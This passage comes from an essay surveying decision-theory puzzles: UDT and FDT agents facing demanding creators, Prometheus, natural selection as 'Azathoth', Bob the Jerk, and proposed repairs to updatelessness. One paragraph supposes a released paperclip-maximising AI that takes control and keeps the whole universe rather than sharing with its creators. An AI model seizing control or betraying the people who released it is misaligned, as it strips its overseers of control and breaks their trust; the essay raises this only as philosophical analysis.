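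This protects other people only if she cares about them a great deal. Suppose she values a stranger's life a thousandth as much as her own existence. If her parents wanted her to kill people and their forecasts are right 99.9% of the time, UDT requires her to kill as many as 998. A CDT agent who cares just as little about strangers kills nobody, because he already exists and killing would gain him nothing. Concern for others also does little to prevent self-mutilation, since the agent herself suffers nearly all the harm.

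### Could refusing deter such creators?

Another reply is that people should refuse in order to discourage creators from making such demands. The commenter who suggested this thinks refusing evil parents is collectively rational even if it isn't individually rational. He similarly proposes asking Omega to help find Prometheus and punish him as in the Greek myth.

UDT agents refuse to pay blackmailers because a blackmailer who expects them to refuse leaves them alone, which is what they want. This reason doesn't apply to a creator's demands, because a creator who expects them to refuse never creates them.

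Whether refusing works depends on whether the creator would rather have a disobedient child than no child. Suppose two parents can predict perfectly whether their child will obey. An obedient child is worth 8 to them, a disobedient one is worth 3, and having no child is worth 0. The child's life is worth 10 to her, and obeying would lower that by 6.

| | Parents insist on obedience | Parents would accept any child |
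|---|---|---|
| Child would obey | Parents 8, child 4 | Parents 8, child 4 |
| Child would refuse | Parents 0, child 0 | Parents 3, child 10 |

If the parents adapt to the child, she should refuse, because they would rather have a child who refuses than no child. If she has to adapt to parents who will insist whatever she does, she should obey, because 4 is better than 0. Knowing who acts first doesn't settle which case applies, because the parents decide years before she does but may be responding to their forecast of her.

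A UDT agent must use her prior to decide. Let s be the probability that her parents would insist even if they knew she would refuse.

- Obey: 4
- Refuse: (1 − s) × 10

She refuses if s is below C divided by E, which is 60% here. So she is more willing to resist larger demands. If obeying would take 99% of the value of her life, she refuses unless she is at least 99% sure that her parents would have insisted.

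So UDT can recommend refusing without requiring the agent to sacrifice herself for the group. If many possible children share her decision procedure, she counts the effect of all their refusals when she chooses her policy. But if the others would obey, her refusal achieves very little, because a creator with a thousand blueprints can create one of them instead.

The parents might respond by making themselves into people who insist. If they would do this only because they expect her to give in, she can adopt a policy of refusing even parents who insist, so that they gain nothing by it. This policy doesn't work against a creator who has his own reasons for insisting. HonoreDB's Prometheus creates the people who please him, and nothing in the story suggests that he would change his tastes if everyone were going to disappoint him. A UDT agent therefore complies with him. He wins by being stubborn,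 much as the human in Slepnev's game got $9 by writing down her number without considering what the UDT agent would do.

Soares isn't sure that this kind of agent should give in even to someone who is stubborn by nature. If she does, other people have a reason to make themselves stubborn and hide that they did it on purpose. This could justify refusing Prometheus, but only if she gives enough prior weight to creators who would imitate him by pretending to be inflexible. It's hard to say how much weight she should give them.

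### A father who reasoned the same way

In Schwarz's case Procreation, an agent gives up most of what makes his life good although nobody demands it. A man is deciding whether to have children and knows that having them would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. He would much rather exist miserably than not exist. If following FDT meant having no children, his father would probably have had none and the man would not exist, so under FDT he should have children.

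Heighn's *Defending Functional Decision Theory* adds the assumptions that a life without children is worth $1,000,000 to the son, that a life with them is worth $100,000, and that there is a 99% chance his father did what FDT recommends.

- Have children: 0.99 × $100,000 = $99,000
- Have none: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

These figures are the same as for the creator who demanded $900,000. A CDT agent with the same father treats his existence as settled, has no children and gets the full $1,000,000.

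The case is stranger than the Prometheus problem because the father isn't predicting what his son will do. He had a child because of his reasoning about his own father, and would have done so whatever his son was going to be like. Schwarz uses the case to show that FDT agents look beyond the effects of their own dispositions. Someone designing a person for Prometheus to inspect might sensibly make her a one-boxer, since that would affect whether Prometheus created her, but making the son willing to have children couldn't have affected his father.

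One of Schwarz's readers, artifax, objected that the story is inconsistent. If a father always makes the same choice as his son, then he had a child, despite the misery it caused him, because he was reasoning in the same way about the grandfather, and the grandfather about the great-grandfather. The chain has to begin with someone who had no such reason. That man would have stayed childless, so none of his descendants would exist to face the problem. artifax added that if the father only probably made the same choice, following FDT makes you more likely to exist, so FDT still does better.

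Schwarz replied that he had always meant the probabilistic version, so CDT agents can do better. He also saw no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in this case.

The regress isn't a serious problem for the probabilistic version. The family needs only one ancestor who had a child for some other reason, perhaps by accident. If that ancestor's son can't tell that he is near the start of the line, he will think his father probably reasoned as he does, and will have children too.

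The statistical question is harder because its answer depends on what you hold fixed. Suppose fathers follow their theory 99% of the time and the sons always do.

| | Son follows FDT | Son follows CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Father followed FDT | 99% likely to exist; has children; life worth $100,000 | 99% likely to exist; childless; life worth $1,000,000 |
| Father followed CDT | 1% likely to exist; childless; life worth $1,000,000 | 1% likely to exist; childless; life worth $1,000,000 |

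Schwarz compares two sons of an FDT father who are equally likely to exist, and finds that the one who follows CDT has a much better life. Heighn considers the comparison unfair because the FDT son's choice is linked to whether he exists, while the CDT son's isn't. Heighn therefore prefers Procreation*, the version mentioned earlier, in which your father followed the same decision procedure as you and CDT agents hardly ever exist. In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, Heighn is surprised that Schwarz didn't notice the unfairness.

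Heighn also claims that giving everyone a CDT father would rig the problem the other way: FDT agents would be happy and childless, while CDT agents would almost certainly not exist. This seems to be a mistake, because both sons would then have a father who probably decided against children, and the FDT agent would be just as unlikely to exist as the CDT agent. As the table shows, if you hold the father fixed, a son never does worse by following CDT.

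FDT does better only if the father's theory changes along with the son's, as it does in Procreation*. A commenter replied to Heighn that the son already exists, so you can call this a win for FDT only if you think he should care about how many branches of reality he exists in. Heighn answered that a son who exists and always makes the same choice as his father must have children, and therefore can't be a CDT agent. But if their choices match perfectly, the son has nothing left to decide. If they match only 99% of the time, an occasional CDT agent does exist, and he is much happier for having had no children.

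The blogger omnizoid, Heighn's opponent in the debate, doesn't think it would matter if FDT agents did better. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid distinguishes choosing rationally from being the best kind of agent, as MacAskill does. The sequel, *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, adds Gibbard and Harper's point that being rational sometimes leaves an agent worse off. This is a reasonable answer to Procreation*, where the CDT agent is unlucky to have had a CDT father. CDT doesn't need this defence in Schwarz's own comparison, because his two sons have the same father and differ only in what they choose.

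### Creators who would have made you anyway

The parents who were 99.9% certain of having a Celtics fan may have known only that nearly everyone in Boston supports the team, and nothing about their particular child. They would then have been just as certain if their child was going to hate basketball.

To allow for this, let a be the probability that your parents would have had you if your policy were to comply, and b the probability if it were to refuse. A UDT agent who values existing complies when:

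C < E × (1 − b/a)

With Prometheus, a is p and b is 1 − p, which gives the earlier formula. If your parents went by what people in Boston are usually like, a and b are equal, so you shouldn't give up anything to please them. Even if they were 99.9% certain and right about you, that makes no difference unless a different policy of yours would have changed their minds.

HonoreDB joked that the Prometheus argument suggests "a truly marvelous hack" for making an AI that wants to do what its creators intended. Soares argues that the hack wouldn't work by default. Suppose people release a powerful AI that wants only to make paperclips, hoping that it will give them half the universe out of gratitude. Once in control, the AI considers whether they would have kept it locked up if it were going to betray them. If they were only guessing, they would have released it either way, so it keeps everything.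 To get their half, they would have to understand its mind well enough to foresee whether it would share, and release it only if it would. Soares suspects that anyone who understood minds that well could build an AI that helped them without a bargain.

Ordinary parents can't foresee their children's choices in this way either. A commenter on the Prometheus thread who favours UDT suspects that the logical correlations between ordinary people are low, and that UDT therefore gives the usual advice about things like whether to have children, but didn't know how to do the calculation. Even a very weak correlation could matter if you value your existence highly. Suppose your parents had a 50.1% chance of having you if you would grant their wish and a 49.9% chance if you wouldn't. A UDT agent who valued existing at $10 million would then pay up to about $40,000, or 0.4% of that value, to grant a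 wish she doesn't share.

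## Do evolution and merely possible beings have the same claim on you?

Prometheus and the demanding parents all foresaw something about the person they created. In the second part of *You're in Newcomb's Box*, HonoreDB replaces Prometheus with natural selection, which foresees nothing. He nicknames it Azathoth, after a mindless god in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, and argues that people who one-box owe something to natural selection too.

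### The Azathoth argument

HonoreDB begins with ordinary explanations. A knife has a handle so you can hold it without cutting yourself. You have eyebrows because they keep rain and sweat out of your eyes. Taken literally, these explanations explain why something exists by what it does later. We usually treat them as shorthand for a longer story about designers who knew how people hold knives, or about ancestors whose eyebrows helped them survive.

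But a one-boxer already says that Box B is full because she isn't going to take Box A, even though the predictor filled it earlier. HonoreDB thinks she should therefore likewise accept that she exists because she is going to have lots of children.

If so, any theory that recommends one-boxing, or paying Parfit's driver, also recommends having as many descendants as possible. HonoreDB thinks this would often be harmless, since natural selection also shaped our moral feelings. But cheating, rape and murder can also leave someone with more descendants, and in those cases the recommendation is repugnant. He tells one-boxers to "make sacrifices", though not to obey natural selection in everything. He doesn't want people to live this way, and he ends by asking readers to refute him.

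A UDT agent should give up nothing for natural selection if it would have produced her whatever her policy was, just as she should give up nothing for parents who would have had her anyway. HonoreDB's argument therefore works only if the agent's policy about having children affects whether she was born.

### What natural selection responded to

One commenter answered that natural selection produces descendants of those who reproduced. It contains no model of you and no computation like yours, so there is nobody to trade with. Another pointed out that creating something because you predict it will work is different from killing things that don't work. Over many generations in a stable environment, the two processes give much the same results, which is why it's usually harmless to talk as if evolution planned ahead. But they differ in what they imply for any one individual. In many species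 most individuals never reproduce, and they exist anyway because their parents did.

HonoreDB anticipated the objection that you can't trade with something that has no mind. He replies that you should one-box even if Omega tells you that a physical law, not a predictor, determines whether there is money in the box. He is right that the predictor doesn't need a mind. But under his physical law, the money depends on what *you* will do, whereas natural selection depended on what your ancestors did.

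A UDT agent can't dismiss Azathoth just because her ancestors' success is already settled. The million in a transparent box is also settled, and she still leaves the $1,000 behind. She needs to show that her ancestors' choices don't depend on hers.

One commenter tried to show this by matching the case to the smoking lesion, where a lesion causes both smoking and cancer.

| Smoking lesion | Azathoth |
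|---|---|
| Smoking | Acting virtuously, against your evolved drives |
| Not smoking | Giving in to them and having as many children as you can |
| Having the lesion | Having genes that incline you to virtue, and so a smaller chance of having been born |

On this view, any theory that one-boxes in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the lesion problem has no trouble with Azathoth. FDT and UDT are supposed to do both. An ordinary EDT agent has no trouble either, because she knows she exists, so her choice can't be evidence against it. The argument would work best on someone who followed an updateless version of EDT and cared about everything her policy is correlated with.

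Someone replied that the lesion affects only whether you feel an urge to smoke, so once you have felt it, your choice can't make any difference. Whether your genes get passed on, they argued, does depend on your final decision. The response was that your decision affects whether your genes are passed on *after* you, but not whether they were passed on before you.

A defender of the Azathoth argument then suggested looking at genes instead of people. Suppose a gene, G, affects whether people decide to have children. If G makes people decide against it, your ancestors who carried G would have had no children, and you wouldn't exist. If we treat a decision as setting the output of the algorithm behind it, then by deciding to have children you also set what G did in your ancestors.

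The reply was that this is false, because even if G discourages people from having children, your ancestors had some and you exist. A UDT agent needs a better answer, since this one again relies on what has already happened. She could say that G isn't her decision procedure. A gene that merely affects a decision is only one influence on it, so she can imagine deciding differently while G has the same effect as always. Only a gene that completely settled the decision would link her choice to her ancestors' choices in the way the argument requires.

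Another commenter thought that genes are too crude to settle anything so specific. Genes push people towards status and sex, but have little influence on whether they use birth control. So if you want to satisfy Azathoth, you can give in to your desires and use contraception. This might work for humans, but as someone pointed out, it leaves open what an alien whose genes controlled its behaviour more tightly should do.

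### Reasoning as your ancestors did

Perhaps the link is through reasoning instead of genes. HonoreDB says that ideas opposed to having children have existed throughout history, so your ancestors could also have reasoned their way to not having any.

Even a weak link between a UDT agent's policy and her ancestors' behavior would matter, because she had a very long line of ancestors and every one of them had to have a child. If her policy were to have no children, each person in a line going back 1,000 generations would have been slightly less likely to have the child she descends from.

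| Reduction in each ancestor's chance | Her chance of existing, relative to a policy of having children | Most she would give up, as a share of E |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 1% |
| None | 100% | Nothing |

So she needs the link between her and people who lived 20,000 years ago to be almost exactly zero, not just small.

There is good reason to think it is, at least for anyone who sides with Azathoth because of HonoreDB's argument. Her ancestors had children because they wanted them, or wanted sex, or had no reliable way to avoid it. None of them did it to make their own birth more likely. If she has an extra child for that reason, she is using reasoning they never used, and deciding differently wouldn't change anything they did. Someone who thinks about children in the ordinary way may well have more in common with her great-grandmother,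 but she isn't being asked to sacrifice anything.

A commenter described a planet where the argument would work. Conditions there stay almost the same for an unimaginable number of generations. Only spores survive from each period to the next, so nobody can leave a message or build on earlier technology. An inhabitant who works out the Azathoth argument can assume that countless ancestors did too, and the commenter said he would take it very seriously there. The case is like Procreation, where the father had a child for the same reason as his son, but with a much longer line of ancestors.

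Another commenter thought the Earth could not become such a planet even if the argument caught on, because nobody has a reason to act on it unless many of their ancestors already did. But if several generations acted on it by mistake, their descendants might have a reason to continue.

### Predictors that evolved

HonoreDB wasn't entirely convinced that replacing Prometheus with evolution should change your answer. He offered two versions of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor isn't a person with foresight.

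In one variant of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is an evolved process, trained on copies of every human mind that has existed, in the order they lived. It predicts without any awareness that it is doing so. In the other, Omega makes no prediction but finds the past player who most reminds him of you, and puts $1,000,000 in Box B if that player one-boxed. HonoreDB thinks you should one-box in both if the prize is large enough.

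A commenter did the calculation for the second version, supposing that you have a 95% chance of choosing as that player did.

- One-boxing: 0.95 × $1,000,000 = $950,000
- Two-boxing: 0.95 × $1,000 + 0.05 × $1,001,000 = $51,000

These are the same expected payoffs as for an ordinary predictor who is right 95% of the time, so an EDT agent should treat the two alike. An FDT or UDT agent needs to know why she and the other player usually agree. If they both work through the problem in the same way, Omega can learn what her procedure outputs from the other player's choice. If they just come from the same town, their choices are only correlated, and she takes both boxes.

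The commenter then supposed that Omega bases its decision on what your parents did, and that you exist only because they one-boxed, so you know that the box is full. You will probably one-box as they did, but the 5% of people who don't will get an extra $1,000. A UDT agent can't reason this way, because she would then also have to take both boxes when the boxes are transparent.

The evolved predictor is a better example for HonoreDB. If it has become good at modelling how people reason, an FDT agent one-boxes, because how the predictor acquired that ability doesn't matter. But this shows only that evolution could produce a predictor. You could trade with the predictor without owing anything to the process that produced it, just as you can owe money to a banker without owing any to the banker's ancestors.

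### Where do predictors begin?

So a supporter of FDT or UDT can refuse Azathoth's demands by distinguishing predictors from mere correlations. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that there is no sharp line between the two in nature.

MacAskill imagines a physical process, S, which tends to make people one-box and also tends to put money in the opaque box. Like the lesion, S does not predict your choice, so FDT recommends two-boxing. Now suppose that S affects the box through another agent, who examines S, sees that it will make you one-box, and puts the money in. MacAskill presumes that FDT now recommends one-boxing, and asks why it should matter that the causal chain runs through an agent. He also asks what happens if this agent barely understands what she is doing.

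This version doesn't threaten FDT much, since its supporters don't have to one-box just because an agent has looked at S. If S is a gene, that agent is only reading a genetic test. FDT's recommendation depends on whether anything in the chain models your reasoning.

MacAskill's other version avoids this reply. It uses a long series of Newcomb problems in which S becomes slightly more complicated and slightly more like a predictor each time. FDT recommends two-boxing at the start and one-boxing at the end, so its recommendation must flip somewhere in between. He finds it very implausible that a tiny change in S's physical make-up could affect whether you should take one box or two.

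Nobody minds that EDT's recommendation flips when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, because the two options are worth almost the same at that point, so a flip isn't strange in itself. FDT's recommendation could also flip where the options are worth almost the same, if its followers were unsure whether S models them. Let k be the probability that S models them, and suppose that S is right 99% of the time if it does. One-boxing is then worth $979,000 more than two-boxing if S models them, and $1,000 less if it doesn't.

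- Expected gain from one-boxing: k × $979,000 − (1 − k) × $1,000

This is positive when k is above about 0.1%. As S becomes more like a predictor, k rises gradually, and the recommendation flips when almost nothing is at stake.

However, this reply assumes there is a line that we're unsure about, whereas MacAskill thinks there isn't one. To answer him fully, FDT would need an account on which the box can depend on your procedure to some degree. Its supporters don't have such an account, for the same reason that they can't always say when two processes run the same algorithm.

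MacAskill adds that most forecasters wouldn't model you at all. One might know only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. Demski suggested to him that FDT should recommend two-boxing in such cases. MacAskill replied that this gives up much of the theory's appeal, because one-boxing was attractive for reasons that had nothing to do with how the forecaster works.

That is a problem for anyone who wanted a theory that always one-boxes. But if you one-box whenever the box is correlated with your choice, and you also refuse to update on your own existence, it is hard to see how you can refuse Azathoth. HonoreDB and MacAskill both challenge the same unclear boundary, but HonoreDB would extend FDT's reasoning across it, while MacAskill would abandon the theory.

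### Bob the Jerk

In June 2012, another LessWrong post, which linked back to HonoreDB's, introduced a problem called Creating Bob the Jerk. Bob is an unpleasant being who doesn't exist and isn't your creator. His company would make your life worse, and Omega has left you a machine that could create him. But in worlds where Bob exists and you don't, he would have the chance to create you, and would do so only if you would create him. Should you use the machine?

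You know that Bob didn't create you, so you owe him nothing for your own life. If you create him, you make your life worse, and versions of you in other possible worlds benefit. In this respect Bob's case is more like the counterfactual mugging than like the Prometheus case.

A commenter worked out when a UDT agent should agree. Let Y be the utility she gets from each day without Bob, X the amount of that utility he would take away, and zero the utility of not existing.

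| Her policy | Worlds that start with her | Worlds that start with Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Create Bob | Y − X | Y − X |
| Don't create him | Y | 0 |

If both kinds of world are equally likely, creating him gives her Y − X on average, and refusing gives her Y/2. She should therefore create him if he would take away less than half her daily utility. If a day is worth 100 to her and Bob would take away 30, she averages 70 by creating him and 50 by refusing. If he would take away 60, she averages only 40 by creating him.

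Another commenter objected that the two kinds of world might not be equally likely. If she lives in a thousand universes and Bob in only one, she makes her life worse in a thousand universes to gain a life in one more. Let w be how many times likelier her worlds are than his. She should create him only if:

X < Y / (w + 1)

If w is 1,000, Bob can take away at most 1/1,001 of her utility. If a day is worth 100 to her, the annoyance he causes would have to reduce that by less than 0.1.

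The same commenter argued that w must be enormous. Bob has to analyse her decision procedure, so any full description of him includes a description of her. That makes him more complicated than she is, and priors usually give more weight to simpler things. In one standard prior, each additional binary digit in a description halves the weight. If Bob's description were only ten digits longer than hers, her worlds would be about a thousand times likelier than his.

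The first commenter replied that she also has to describe Bob to herself before she can make a deal with him. If her description is complete, each of them contains a description of the other and w is close to 1. If it is only rough, many beings fit it, and she has to decide whether to deal with all of them.

Suppose there are nine kinds of Bob, each as likely to exist without her as she is to exist without them, so that there are ten equally likely kinds of world. If she refuses, she gets Y in one of them. If she agrees, she lives with all nine Bobs and gets Y − 9X in all ten. She should agree even if the nine Bobs together take away almost 90% of her utility.

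Someone else objected that the bargain makes no sense because Bob is by definition someone you created, so he can't exist without you. The reply was that under UDT you consider all computable universes, and if your brain can partly simulate Bob, some universe probably contains a more complete version of him that you didn't create.

### Anti-Bob

The commenter who thought Bob very improbable also invented an Anti-Bob, who creates you if you *don't* create Bob, and creates you and tortures you for eternity if you do. Anyone who takes Bob seriously should take Anti-Bob seriously too, although the commenter considered Anti-Bob even less likely.

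Leaving out the torture at first, suppose your own worlds have a weight of 1, Bob's a weight of b and Anti-Bob's a weight of c.

- Create Bob: (1 + b) × (Y − X)
- Don't create him: (1 + c) × Y

If b and c are equal, you should refuse to give up anything for Bob, since Anti-Bob makes refusing just as good for your chances of existing. If b is larger, you should give up less than you would if Bob were the only one.

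The torture makes Anti-Bob matter even when he is very unlikely. Suppose that Bob's worlds are as likely as yours, that he would take away only 10% of your utility, and that a day of torture is 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary day is good. Without Anti-Bob, the deal is clearly worth making. But it stops being worthwhile once c is above about 0.0008, when Anti-Bob is still about 1,250 times rarer than Bob.

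The other commenter answered that you could also imagine an anti-you, who would create Bob and torture him if he created you. Such beings are easy to invent, and UDT has no rule for weighing them. No-mega, who rewards people for refusing to pay Omega, raised the same problem for the counterfactual mugging. There you could at least argue about how common each sort of predictor is, but nobody has observed a Bob or an Anti-Bob.

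Anti-Bob also affects the case of the creator who demands a sacrifice. Suppose that for every creator who makes only people he expects to comply, there is an equally likely creator who makes only people he expects would refuse the first, and who asks nothing of them. Each creator predicts correctly with probability p.

- Comply: p × (E − C) + (1 − p) × E = E − p × C
- Refuse: (1 − p) × E + p × E = E

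A UDT agent with this prior refuses any demand that would leave her worse off, even after Omega tells her which of the two created her, because she doesn't update on what he says. So UDT requires her to mutilate herself only if her prior favours cruel creators over their opposites by enough. This is some comfort, but with such a prior she might have to make sacrifices for a creator she knows she never had.

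### Insurance sold too late

In *Acausal trade*, Armstrong (2017) rejects such bargains without arguing about the prior. Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who can't affect each other, where each does what the other wants because it expects the other to do the same. Some people think it should include agents who never exist. You would then act on a compromise between all the values an agent might have had, ignoring the fact that you exist and have the values you do.

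Armstrong accepts the usual case for one-boxing and for paying Omega on tails, but he thinks it depends on the profit an agent makes by committing itself early enough. An agent that first thinks about the counterfactual mugging when Omega says "tails" gains nothing by paying. Armstrong thinks it was lucky not to have committed itself earlier, and he sees no reason for it to pay anyway.

Armstrong gives a variant where Omega asks you to pay because 17 × 19 = 323. You may not know at first whether that is true, and you could hurry to commit yourself while still unsure. He thinks you should obviously do the multiplication instead.

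Sensible agents usually commit themselves early, but an agent can't commit to anything before it exists. Suppose Omega tells you there was a 50% chance that someone with radically different and stupid values would have been born in your place. Should you do anything to further those values?

Suppose you could do that person a favour that loses you 1 unit of value, measured by your own values, and they would have done you a favour worth 10 units.

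- Expected value before either of you exists: 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 10 = 4.5
- Value once you exist: −1

You would both have signed such an agreement if you could have met beforehand. But by the time you can sign, you already know that you will be the one who pays. Armstrong calls this selling non-existence insurance too late. The same is true of making a deal with Bob or obeying Prometheus.

Armstrong allows some exceptions. Agreeing may benefit you if, as in the Prometheus problem, you might be a simulation that someone ran before the real you existed. Complying may also benefit you if a large network of agents punishes those who don't. And if every possible world is as real as ours, a view called modal realism, you may care about what happens in worlds where you were never born. Armstrong regards this last case as ordinary acausal trade, since the other party exists.

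His argument works well against anyone who defends UDT by arguing that other agents would want to adopt it. No existing agent would gain by adopting its policy on deals made before birth. Humans don't already follow UDT, so they have no reason to start honouring such deals or to build machines that do. But the argument gives an agent who already follows UDT no reason to stop. Profit was never her reason for agreeing to the deal. She judges her policy by its expected value under her prior, which is 4.5, and will keep doing so however late the insurance arrives.

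### Creating someone for their own sake

A simpler argument for creating Bob is that you would want him to create you. Carlsmith (2021) argues this way about people in general in *Making happy people is good. Just ask the golden rule*. He disagrees with Jan Narveson's slogan, which many philosophers sympathise with, that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. He thinks that if you create someone who will have a wonderful life, you do something very significant for them, and he would hope that anyone deciding whether to create *him* wouldn't be neutral.

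Carlsmith's opponents hold the view, familiar from the Prometheus problem, that never existing can't be worse for anyone. In *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem*, Pummer illustrates this view with a button that would create a woman called Eve, who would have 60 happy years and no suffering, without making anyone else worse off. Pummer says that if you don't press it, Eve can make no "ghostly" complaints.

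The philosopher W. V. Quine went further and held that only the interests of actual people matter, including those who will exist in the future. Gustafsson (2024), in *The Need for Merely Possible People*, points out a known difficulty with this view, which is that what you ought to do can depend on what you actually do. Suppose Bob's life would be miserable. If you create him, he is actual, so his misery counts and you have done wrong. If you don't create him, he is merely possible, so his misery was no reason to refrain.

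Even if Carlsmith is right, his reason for creating Bob is very different from UDT's. It depends on whether Bob's life would be good for Bob, and it applies just as much if Bob would never have created you. It also has to be weighed against other considerations, including how unpleasant Bob would be to everyone else, which Carlsmith says is a further and more complicated question. A UDT agent who cares only about herself ignores Bob's happiness and considers only whether he would have created her.

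Natural selection has no life that could go better or worse, so the golden rule gives you no reason to have children for its sake. The children might have good lives, and on Carlsmith's view that is a reason to have them. But it would be just as good a reason even if your existence hadn't depended on your ancestors reproducing.

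## What repairs have been proposed, and what does each cost?

Many people like UDT's advice about Newcomb's problem but don't want to create Bob or obey a cruel god. They could try to change UDT just enough to avoid the advice they dislike. Others would rather start with CDT and add just enough to get the million. We can test each repair on four cases from earlier sections.

- Transparent boxes: you can see the million in Box B. Do you leave the $1,000?
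- Bomb: you can see the bomb in Left, and taking Right costs $100. Which do you take?
- Prometheus: he created you because he expected you to take only Box B. Do you take both?
- A costly demand: a creator made you because he expected you to give up $900,000 of a life worth $1,000,000. Do you comply?

A UDT agent leaves the $1,000, takes Left, takes one box from Prometheus and complies with the demand. A CDT agent does the opposite in all four cases. Someone who wants to leave the $1,000 but agrees with CDT about the other three needs a theory between the two.

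### Updating only on your own existence

The smallest change to UDT is to let the agent rule out worlds where she never exists, while staying updateless about everything else. Armstrong's point that insurance against non-existence always comes too late gives her a reason to do this. Every world she still considers contains her, so she takes both boxes from Prometheus and refuses the costly demand. She still burns to death in Bomb, and she still leaves the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem because the predictor there doesn't decide whether she exists.

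"Exists" has to mean "exists at some time". Suppose Parfit's hitchhiker would update on being alive *now* once she reached town. She would then rule out the worlds where the driver left her to die, so she would keep her $1,000. The driver foresees this and leaves her in the desert. To avoid that, she must keep considering the worlds where she lived for a time but died in the desert.

In the next cases, the penalty for not paying comes earlier in her life. A predictor who is right 99% of the time forecasts whether she will pay $1,000 when she is thirty. In each case, she values what he could take from her at $1,000,000.

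| If he expects her not to pay | UDT agent | Agent who updates on her existence |
|---|---|---|
| She dies in the desert at 29 | Pays | Pays |
| She dies an hour after birth | Pays | Pays |
| She dies as a day-old embryo | Pays | Pays if the embryo was already her |
| Her parents never conceive her | Pays | Keeps the money |

A UDT agent does the same calculation in every row and finds that paying is worth $989,010 and refusing $10,000. The repaired agent has to change her answer at some point, which could be conception, birth or when she first became able to reason. It's hard to see why any of these should decide whether she hands over $1,000 thirty years later.

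She can reply that somebody who dies loses a life, whereas somebody who was never conceived loses nothing. That's reasonable for the top and bottom rows, but it gives her no way to decide where to draw the line between them. She could avoid a sudden jump by giving partial weight to worlds where she was conceived but died in the womb. But her evidence can't justify that weight, because she is as sure that she was born as that she was conceived. The weight would instead reflect how much those worlds matter to her.

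The repaired agent can also go wrong by reasoning from the fact that she exists. Suppose the predictor in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, with an opaque Box B, also decides whether to create her. If it expects her to one-box, it creates her and puts the million in Box B. Otherwise it does neither. The repaired agent knows that she exists, infers that Box B must be full, and takes both boxes. She would one-box if the predictor created everybody, so giving her a second reason to one-box makes her two-box. She could try to learn that she exists without drawing any conclusions from it, but then her probabilities would no longer be coherent.

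### Giving non-existence no value

The problem may lie in UDT's values rather than its evidence. Assigning zero utility to never existing doesn't help, because a UDT agent who does so still takes one box from Prometheus. To give non-existence no value, good or bad, she has to leave it out of the expected-utility sum.

One repair is to average each policy's value over only the worlds where the agent would exist if she followed it. In the Prometheus problem, this means dividing by the chance that he creates her.

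- One-boxing: p × (E + $100) / p = E + $100
- Two-boxing: (1 − p) × (E + $200) / (1 − p) = E + $200

She takes both boxes, and she refuses the costly demand for the same reason. But using this average leads to strange choices in other cases. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she has a life worth 100, whatever her policy. If it lands tails, she exists only if she is the kind of person who accepts small gifts, and her life is then worth 60. In either world, somebody will offer her a gift worth 1.

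- Accept gifts: (101 + 61) / 2 = 81
- Refuse gifts: 100

So she refuses a gift that would benefit her, to avoid having had a second life that was good but worse than the first. This is the old objection to average utilitarianism, applied to one person's possible lives.

She could instead compare two policies only in worlds where she exists under both. She then accepts the gift, because she exists under both policies only if the coin lands heads, and in that case the gift makes her better off. But with Prometheus, her choice depends on how he makes mistakes. If he sometimes misreads a blueprint, he creates her as a one-boxer when he reads it correctly and as a two-boxer when he doesn't. No world contains her under both policies, so she has nothing to compare. If he sometimes creates people without reading their blueprints, she exists under both policies in some worlds, and in those she gets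 another $100 by taking both boxes.

This method can also rank policies in a circle. In the following example, a dash means that she doesn't exist.

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1 | 2 | – |
| Policy B | – | 1 | 2 |
| Policy C | 2 | – | 1 |

A beats B in World 2, B beats C in World 3, and C beats A in World 1. So whichever policy she picks, she prefers another.

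Comparing only shared worlds also makes her ignore misery. If accepting a gift meant a sadist would create her in some other world and torture her, she would accept it anyway, because she doesn't exist in that world if she refuses. If she counted miserable lives but still ignored happy ones, she would object to a policy that gave her a wonderful extra life with a one in a million chance of misery, since only the misery would count.

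Neither method changes what she does with the transparent boxes or the bomb, because she exists in all of those worlds, even those where she burns to death.

### Starting from a later prior

A more general repair is to choose a moment when the agent becomes updateless. She accepts everything she knows at that moment and judges policies by the probabilities she has then. If she starts at age twenty, she already knows that she exists, so she takes both boxes from Prometheus and refuses the costly demand. She still leaves the $1,000 and takes Left, because she sees the million and the bomb after she starts.

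To survive Bomb, she would have to start again after reading the note, but if she can do that whenever she learns something unwelcome, she is just an agent who updates on what she learns.

It's hard to say when she should start. If she uses the prior she had as a child, she may have to follow policies based on a religion she has since rejected. If she starts late, she loses the benefit of policies that depend on not yet knowing something. And there may never have been a time when she knew about Omega's offer but not how the coin landed, so she may have to invent a state of mind she was never in.

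This is harder when the uncertainty is about mathematics. Suppose you are building an AI that will face a counterfactual mugging about the trillionth digit of pi, and you will receive its winnings. You can't calculate the digit, but the AI can. Paying is the better policy by your probabilities, so you want the AI to pay even if it has proved that the digit makes it lose. An AI that started from its own knowledge of arithmetic would refuse. To pay, it would have to act on your uncertainty about the digit, and nobody knows how to build a prior that stays unsure about something the agent has proved.

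Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) gives an example of how following an old prior can keep costing you money. You pay Omega $100 in a counterfactual mugging. A week later Omega returns with the same offer and explains that it is using the same coin toss. Judged by your prior, paying is as good a policy as it was the first time, so if Omega comes every week for a year, you pay $5,200 on a toss whose result you have known since the first week.

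Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), propose letting an agent revise its prior when it becomes aware of a possibility it had never considered, then reassess its plan using the revised prior. They worry that competition might push early AI systems to commit themselves before they have thought of everything relevant. LessWrong's summary page of the same name says the aim is to allow some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

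This would help an agent who had never thought of No-mega, the being who rewards people for refusing to pay Omega. She could add No-mega to her prior and reconsider whether paying is a good policy. But it doesn't seem to help with Prometheus. When Omega tells her about him, she learns that such creators are possible and that one of them created her. An open-minded agent takes account of the first fact without updating on the second, so she still considers worlds where Prometheus left her blueprint in the file. If she values existing and gives enough weight to creators like him, she one-boxes, whereas an agent who simply started at twenty would have taken both boxes.

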